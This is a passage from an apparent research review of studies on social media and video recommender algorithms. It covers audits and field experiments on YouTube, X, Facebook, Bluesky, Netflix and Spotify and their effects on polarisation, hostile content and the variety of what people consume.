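Following the trail hardly changed how partisan the videos were. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones. But the share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist and similar channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' low counts, because an audit of automated accounts includes recommendations that almost every real viewer ignores.

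The accounts in Haroon and colleagues' audit had watched only one kind of political video. Their homepages look like filter bubbles, but the recommendations were more varied than that history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison experimentally in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

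The team used 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from viewers of mostly far-right news, to compare accounts that followed recommendations with an account that copied the person's own viewing. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate news. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from their sidebars within about 30 videos but stayed longer on their homepages.

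Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap to the user's own preference for partisan content. But the person whose history they copied had been choosing from recommendations, possibly for years. The experiment shows that extreme viewers pick more extreme videos than YouTube would play for them by default. It cannot show whether earlier recommendations shaped that taste, as theories of preference shift propose.

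Audits disagree on which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found that accounts trained on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations. Four months earlier, Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) had published *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. They built their accounts around a different set of political types, and such choices may affect an audit's result as much as the algorithm does.

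### Twitter: angrier tweets from both sides

Another worry about feeds of short posts is that ranking selects the most provocative version of any view. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, and asked users what they thought of the selection. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

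Participants read the tweets from both feeds, usually mixed in random order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and those it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance.

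The ranked feed's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47σ, and among political tweets the difference was 0.75σ. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24σ each. Readers felt angrier (0.27σ), though also slightly happier (0.12σ). The ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side by 0.17σ and better about their own by 0.08σ. The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues reports some of the underlying shares:

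| Share of political tweets that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Users rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall than chronological ones (0.06σ), but rated ranked political tweets lower (−0.18σ). Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so users' behaviour and stated preferences conflicted on politics. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between impulsive and reflective selves, but people may also be reluctant to tell researchers that they enjoy political arguments.

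Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, these tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But the selection also tilted towards the reader's own side. It was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

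The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more. In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side.

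The study recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. To check for readers' bias, the team also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and found the same pattern.

### X: feeds at odds with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' feeds with their basic values, which are more general than a wish to see certain tweets. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and security. A browser extension collected their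 For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

The team then estimated how the values expressed in a post affected its chance of promotion to the For You feed. They used only posts from accounts the participant followed, so the result does not depend on the larger pool of posts from strangers. The feed promoted posts that expressed "conservation" values, which include tradition, security and obedience to rules (coefficient 0.133), and slightly promoted those that expressed openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts that expressed self-enhancement (−0.036) or self-transcendence, which includes caring and concern for nature (−0.054).

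To see whose values these were, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and compared this order with others. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Participants' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values the feed promoted. People therefore followed accounts that roughly shared their values, and X's ranking tended to pick the posts that fitted those values less well. The correlation is weak, and it differs by party:

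| Correlation with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values associated with their likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values associated with their reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values associated with their replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In the replication, the feed was slightly aligned with Republicans' values, so the stable finding is the misalignment for Democrats.

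Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain this result. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the team recorded, yet Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. A small number of objecting replies could therefore lead the feed to show people more posts they object to.

Stanford HAI's article on the study reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures for likes and reposts show the opposite, and only Democrats' replies fit that description. The evidence on replies is also limited. The team had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, and 6.8% of these would be about 65 replies. The 2023 weights also predate the study by more than a year. The researchers call for a causal test of the mechanism.

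Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of the explanation in his response to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke angry reactions. He also said that X had boosted that prediction 15-fold for friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The feed may therefore have changed since Epstein and colleagues studied it.

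### When a feed shows people what they oppose

In Milli and colleagues' data, users saw about three political tweets from their own side for every one from the other in the ranked feed, compared with more than four in the chronological feed. Ranking therefore slightly reduced the imbalance, the opposite of the effect that first worried Pariser, in which conservative friends disappeared from a liberal's feed. Users still mostly saw their own side, so the term "echo chamber" applies to some extent, but the imbalance came from the accounts they chose to follow.

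Sunstein and Pariser wanted people to have more contact with opponents, though presumably not hostile contact. When exposure becomes both more balanced and more hostile, the usual remedies conflict, because adding opposing views may add anger and giving people what they ask for may remove those views. Epstein, asked by 404 Media about feeds ranked by users' values, called the prospect of "value echo chambers" frightening but guessed that many people do want to see a variety of content.

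Whether a feed forms a filter bubble can also depend on the user's politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* summarises an earlier experiment by Twitter staff and academics, which covered about two million users and found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Morosini and colleagues examined how this differs between users. They ran 1,120 automated accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. A language model chose what each account did, following a description of one of 14 invented people. The descriptions drew on census data and a survey of political types.

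The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and political posts than the Following feed. It showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts a larger share of right-leaning posts, and showed right-leaning accounts a smaller share of left-leaning posts. This put right-leaning accounts in something like Pariser's filter bubble, but exposed left-leaning accounts to more posts from the opposing side. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made no consistent difference on average.

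These accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they never wrote replies. The left-leaning ones therefore received extra right-leaning posts without arguing with anybody. Opening the replies under a post may have sent X a signal similar to writing one. Alternatively, the extra posts may have resulted from other users' engagement. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promotes such posts to all its users, Democrats will see more posts that conflict with their values even if they never reply.

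## Field experiments on political exposure and attitudes

Audits don't settle whether a feed changes its readers' politics, so researchers have run experiments that alter the feeds of randomly chosen users. Some experiments switched users from a platform's ranking to chronological order, or the reverse. Switching had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of Facebook and Instagram users, but it shifted some opinions among X users. Other experiments moved, added or removed particular kinds of posts, which slightly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

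### Turning ranking off: Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. The first results appeared in 2023, and the political scientist Andy Guess discusses them in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Guess and colleagues gave some users of both platforms a chronological feed. According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment measured attitudes over three months, according to *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026).

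Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly by having Facebook show some people less content from like-minded sources. They reported the result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Other experiments in the project limited reshared posts or removed political advertisements. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the results of all four experiments as "robust null effects".

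Seeing less content from their own political side did not make participants less hostile to the other side. This counts against the simplest version of the filter bubble theory, in which seeing mostly one's own side quickly makes people more hostile to the other. However, most participants had presumably used these platforms for years, and a few months of a different feed may not undo the effects of the earlier ranking.

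Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also object that Guess and colleagues did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its ranking after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the study, people with the "normal" ranked feed therefore had this emergency version. This mainly affects the findings on misinformation, but it also means that the experiment did not compare chronological order with Facebook's usual ranking throughout.

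### Turning ranking on: X in 2023

X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching feeds in both directions. In summer 2023 they recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a final survey. The 4,965 people who did so fell into four groups, based on their initial and assigned feeds.

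| Share of participants | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
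| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on produced statistically significant changes in all four figures, while turning it off produced none. Switching to the ranked feed also moved an index of all the questions on policies and current events 0.12σ in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Switching to the chronological feed moved the index by only 0.02σ, which was not significant. The chronological comparison included 3,759 people, against 1,206 for the ranked one, so the sample was large enough to detect a reversal.

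Affective polarisation did not change in either direction. People who switched to the ranked feed became more sceptical of Ukraine and of the case against Trump, but they did not feel colder towards the other party or change their own. The shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. Consistent with audits of X, the ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one for both groups.

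After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave similar answers to those who had used it all along. This suggests that most of the effect appears quickly. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so their views may have differed from the start.

### Why turning ranking off may not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts by conservative activists they don't follow. Some users then follow these activists, and continue to see their posts after switching to the chronological feed.

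To check this, the researchers recorded what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, including those of people who had been using the ranked feed. Among people who started with the chronological feed, the share of posts in that feed from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (60% in relative terms) for those who switched to ranking than for those who did not. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. These differences did not exist before the experiment, so seven weeks of ranking had changed what people would see in their chronological feeds.

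Turning off the ranking, as in the Meta experiment, therefore measures what ranking adds from day to day, but not any influence it has already had on which accounts the user follows. This may also explain why quitting a platform can have effects that changing its feed does not, since people who quit also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised.

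The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No participant switched ranking on and then off during the study. The asymmetry comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not, and those who had chosen it were older, whiter, better educated and more interested in news. The result held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match, but they acknowledge that people who want more control over their feeds might also react differently to what they see. Only 599 people supplied feeds at the end.

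The share of people following any conservative account rose by only 3.7 percentage points, so a good part of the change in opinion probably came from posts in the ranked feed itself. People who have changed their minds about a war may keep the new opinion even if the posts stop.

### Moving hostile posts down

Switching a feed from ranked to chronological order changes many things at once. On X, it reduces posts from activists on both sides and from entertainers, and adds posts from news organisations, so its effects on hostility could cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed only how prominently X showed hostile political posts.

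Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their For You feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for violence against it, opposition to cooperation and biased treatment of facts. Posts with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of everything participants saw in a normal feed.

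In summer 2024, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with their usual feeds, they entered one of two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so the treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

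The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimate that feelings between the US parties took about three years to cool by 2.1 degrees. According to Stanford University (2025), the effect held for both parties' supporters, and the tool worked without X's cooperation and without removing any political posts.

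The two effects are similar in size despite unequal changes in exposure. Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 would otherwise have been hostile, so one experiment removed about 15 hostile posts a day and the other added about four. An added post may have had more influence because it always took the reader's side against opponents. But the estimates are too imprecise to compare closely. The confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero. The finding is more credible because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted.

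Short surveys inside the feed also recorded changes in anger and sadness of about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, posting, likes or reshares, although the sample was too small to detect modest effects. In the experiment that removed hostile posts, for instance, people reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group.

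### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues held a competition among researchers to choose three rankers, or ways of changing a feed, and added two of their own. Their browser extension randomly assigned 9,386 US users to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept the platform's order. Each participant's ranker ran on whichever of the three platforms they used.

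| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042σ |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of either party | Not significant |
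| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, until up to 15% of the feed was news | −0.044σ |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the study was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another. For its main result, the team combined the five estimates, as it had planned in advance. Affective polarisation fell by 0.027σ, enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 51st percentile. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points. The team calculates that this reverses about two and a half years of the long-run rise in affective polarisation in the United States.

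Stray and colleagues call the 1.5-point result similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points, but the 2.1 points measure only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include a cooling towards people's own party, so only part of the 1.5 points reflects greater warmth towards opponents. Whether it is good that people like their own party less depends on why one worries about polarisation.

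The evidence for the main result is also modest. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes, and the effect on polarisation was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would be significant at the 5% level. Four of the rankers were designed to affect polarisation, which makes a fluke less likely. Generalised trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100, but empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out depended on the ranker.

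People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The research team does not know why. The increase on X means that X's own ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there. If a company's feed is not the most profitable one possible, switching to a less polarising feed need not reduce its profit. However, Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X.

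Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038σ on an index covering meaningful contact, useful information and upsetting or harmful content. Add News, one of the two rankers that reduced polarisation, had the largest negative effect (−0.068σ). *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other party may be unpleasant to read. Another possible reason is that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team could not test the rankers on users and improve them first. The ranker that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the more promising of the two.

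### Feeds built from scratch on Bluesky

Researchers who alter a feed on X or Facebook still have to start from posts the company has selected. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, could control the whole process. They enrolled 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

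- an engagement feed, which took Bluesky's most popular posts of the past day and week and chose those most like posts the user had engaged with before
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which also predicted engagement but lowered toxic political posts and authors who posted more than five times a day, and raised constructive political posts

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply only to outrage.

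Nobody programmed the engagement feed to favour outrage, so these figures support the view that ranking by popularity and past behaviour is enough to amplify it, even without the heavy weights on replies that Twitter once used. The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, but that result is less informative because the scoring formula includes a penalty for toxicity, although Kellogg Insight writes that the algorithm was not told to moderate content. A reviewer in Brady and colleagues' peer review file called this kind of outcome "almost like a manipulation check", meaning that it mostly confirms that the feed worked as intended.

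The diversified feed's formula rewarded constructive posts, but the feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues found two reasons. About a tenth of the posts that their software labelled constructive also expressed outrage, so the engagement feed promoted them. The diversified feed also limited posts from very active authors, who wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones.

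The engagement feed increased how much people thought members of their own political group disliked the other side, particularly after the election. But its users rated toxic political posts about 5 points less acceptable to other people, on a 100-point scale, than users of the chronological feed did. They also rated the posts less acceptable to themselves. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that users see toxic posts attract angry objections and conclude that the community disapproves. The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

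This experiment could provide little evidence about participants' own hostility, as opposed to their beliefs about other people's hostility. Of the 2,000 people enrolled, 1,475 completed it, or about 500 per feed. Before it began, reviewers had warned that groups of roughly this size were probably too small to detect an effect on partisan animosity. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the researchers designed the engagement feed themselves, so the percentages do not apply directly to X or Facebook.

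### Why the results differ

The experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. The Meta study and the corresponding part of the X study both turned ranking off, and neither found an effect on attitudes. Only the X study also turned ranking on for people who had chosen an unranked feed. Its main finding comes from this group and is hard to check elsewhere, because most social media users already have a ranked feed and few have avoided one long enough to serve as a comparison.

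Results also depend on which attitudes researchers measure. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, such as a war and a set of criminal cases, but not in party loyalty or feelings about the parties. They argue that such loyalties are less likely to change in a few weeks. But Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party in only one week by targeting the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Asking whether "the algorithm" polarises people is therefore too vague, because the answer depends on which posts the alternative feed shows more or less of. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge likewise attributes its difference from the Meta studies to the choice of posts. Meta's changes showed people more from the other side, whereas the Challenge's rankers were designed to promote posts that could bridge the divide.

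The effect also depends on the platform. X has an unusually political audience, and its ranking favoured conservative posts when Gauthier and colleagues studied it. A ranking that amplified both sides equally might leave the average opinion unchanged while moving individuals in opposite directions. The direction of the effect on X in 2023 therefore does not show what ranking does in general, or even what X's current system does.

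Longer experiments have not found larger effects, and Piccardi and colleagues' result after a week is bigger than Stray and colleagues' after several months. One likely reason is that participants in the longer study had less exposure to the changed feeds, because they kept the unaltered ones on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, where the extension worked. Another reason may be that early effects fade. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that efforts to reduce polarisation, most of them single sessions, improve feelings by 5.4 points on average, but there are serious doubts about how long such gains last. A changed feed has a smaller effect but can continue indefinitely.

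Short exposure is also the main limitation of the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (*PNAS*, 2025). The experiments used a simulated video platform instead of people's own accounts, with recommendations that imitated a filter bubble. The limited effects are evidence that briefly watching one-sided videos does little to polarise viewers, but they do not rule out gradual polarisation. Stray and colleagues also caution that results from simulated platforms may not apply to ordinary use.

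Finally, many of these studies cannot detect effects as small as those reported in others. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03σ. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but it remains large. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that turning ranking on at X changed partisanship and affective polarisation by −0.004σ, with a p-value that implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.04σ to 0.03σ. The Challenge's effect of 0.027σ is within that range. A null result in one study can therefore be compatible with a significant effect in another, and both are evidence against a large effect over weeks or months.

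### What people post

All of these experiments changed what some individuals saw, while everyone else used the platform as before. Clementson argues that they therefore miss a second effect of ranking, which is that writers adapt to it and gradually change the supply of posts for everyone, including people who never use a ranked feed. Ranking could then seriously damage public debate even if its effects on individual beliefs are weak.

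An invented example shows how much an experiment could miss. Suppose 20% of political posts would attack opponents if no platform ranked by engagement. After years of ranking, writers have learned that attacks spread, and the share is now 30%. A chronological feed therefore shows 30% attacks, while the ranked feed favours them and shows 40%. An experiment that compares the two feeds finds a difference of 10 percentage points, but the full effect of ranking is 20. If the ranked feed stopped favouring attacks tomorrow, the experiment would find no difference, although 30% of posts would still be attacks, compared with 20% had there been no ranking.

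Stray and colleagues accept the point but expect that adopting one of their rankers across a whole platform would strengthen its effect. Journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively, and users who had become less polarised would share less polarising material. They cite earlier research in which creators did adapt to ranking. But creators could also learn to write posts that a language model rates as constructive without being any fairer to opponents. The size and long-run direction of the additional effect are unknown.

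Brady and colleagues found that the engagement feed did not change what participants posted, but this does not test the objection. The experiment changed what participants read but not the feeds of the people who saw their posts, so an angry post brought them no more attention than before. Most participants were also the wrong people to study. As Kellogg Insight reports, small groups of users write most of the extreme posts and provide most of the engagement with them, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts. Changes in the supply would come mainly from the few users who write extreme posts, and from the politicians, activists and news organisations that post for a living.

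A platform could measure the effect on the supply of posts by changing the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read one another, leaving other communities' feeds unchanged, and comparing what people write in each. It could also randomly vary how widely it spreads certain kinds of posts by particular authors, and check whether those authors write more of them when they reach more people. Outside researchers cannot run either experiment with a browser extension, because it changes what its users read but not how many people see what they write.

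## Field experiments on taste and variety of consumption

Recommendations change what people watch and listen to, but it is harder to show that they change what people like. If someone starts watching more cycling videos, the system may have detected an existing interest or made them like cycling more. They may also have formed a habit, such as opening the app every evening, without liking cycling any more. Netflix, Spotify and a Chinese short-video platform have run large experiments, but these mostly recorded viewing and listening, which any of these three processes could change.

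### Netflix: a shift away from the biggest hits

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Netflix staff measured how routine improvements to the recommender affected viewing. The experiment covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other group received each update as Netflix released it. Engineers changed the models' design, their training data and the weight the models gave to different user actions, but did not design any update to favour titles by popularity.

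| Outcome | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Concentration here is the sum of the squares of each title's share of plays, or the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title. It is 0.5 if plays are split evenly between two titles and 0.1 if they are split evenly among ten. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mostly to the next 45%, and the least popular half gained little.

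The updates therefore made different users' viewing slightly less alike, the opposite of homogenisation. The average user also played more titles, but this doesn't show that anyone's range of interests widened, because the extra titles could be of the same kind, such as a third crime drama.

These effects are small because the experiment compared two versions of an already personalised system. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a statistical model of two million Netflix users' choices to estimate the effects of larger changes to the recommender. Going back to the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%. Both changes would also make consumption less diverse.

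Aridor and colleagues explain the shift towards moderately popular titles with a model in which each user has one title they would like best. The recommender sometimes identifies this title and otherwise recommends a very popular one. For example, 50 of 100 users might like a hit best, 40 a moderately popular title and 10 a niche title. If the system identifies half of the 40 and one of the 10, it recommends the hit to 79 people, the moderately popular title to 20 and the niche title to one. If better technology raises the success rate from 50% to 60% for the moderately popular title and from 10% to 12% for the niche title, the hit goes to about 75 people, the moderately popular title to 24 and the niche title still to about one. Moderately popular titles gain most because they have many potential fans and enough viewing data for the system to identify those fans.

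Nobody's taste changes in this model, so better matching alone could explain the results. This does not rule out changes in taste, which the experiment did not measure.

In the model, extra viewing need not benefit the viewer, because a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's appeal at the moment of choice. Suppose the bonus is 1, and a user values their best title at −0.5, the hit at −2 and doing something else at 0. If Netflix recommends the hit, its appeal rises only to −1 and the user does something else. If Netflix recommends the best title, its appeal rises to +0.5 and the user watches it, even though without the bonus they would rather do something else. Aridor and colleagues interpret the bonus as saved search effort, in which case the user may still have gained. If the bonus only reflects a prominent place on the screen, the user is worse off.

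The evidence on satisfaction is mixed. Users with the updated recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes or to the end, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But they watched a slightly smaller share of their titles for that long, and rated a slightly smaller share positively. This may be because they cared less about the extra titles. Further analysis could not establish whether the matches between users and titles had become better or worse on average.

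### Spotify: a large effect that faded

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that compared personalised podcast recommendations with popular ones. It included 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each user's home screen had a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose the podcasts, based mainly on the music each user had listened to.

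Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, while those who would have listened anyway did not listen more.

The researchers measured how varied each listener's podcasts were across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. They used Shannon entropy, which is zero when someone listens to only one category and rises as their listening spreads more evenly over several. Entropy was 11.5% lower among listeners with personalised shelves than among those in the control group. The two groups were not fully comparable, since personalisation had drawn in extra listeners, but the researchers estimated that variety also fell among people who would have listened either way. Differences between listeners grew by 6%.

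Individual listening therefore narrowed while listeners became less alike, as we would expect from Pariser's filter bubble. In the 2024 simulation by Anwar and colleagues, personalisation had nearly the reverse effect. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment on product sales by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender made customers' purchases more alike without narrowing what each one bought. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

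Streams from parts of the app that the experiment did not alter, such as search and the user's library, rose by 10.5%. Holtz and colleagues saw this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. However, the shelf disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so people who kept listening to a show they had found there would often have reached it through another part of the app.

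The follow-up is more informative. Over the eleven weeks after the experiment, its effects on listening and diversity shrank quickly and in some cases vanished, including in search and the library. If two weeks of personalised recommendations had changed tastes or formed strong habits, the groups should have kept differing. The comparison is reasonably fair, because both groups saw almost identical numbers of podcast recommendations in those weeks. But those numbers fluctuated and were later much lower than in the experiment, so lasting differences had less chance to appear. Spotify also gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, which could have hidden any effect that took longer to develop.

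### A bedtime campaign that kept people watching

Recommendations stayed fixed during the Spotify experiment, but Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a system that continued to learn from its users. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

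The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Night-time use was still 6.9% higher a week later and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use remained nearly 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

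The feeds still differed after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in relative terms, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most had often appeared, before the campaign, in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. By then the platform was applying the same ranking rules to both groups, and random assignment had made the groups alike at the start. The lasting difference must therefore have come from data the system had recorded about its users since the campaign began, which is good evidence that its estimates of their tastes had changed.

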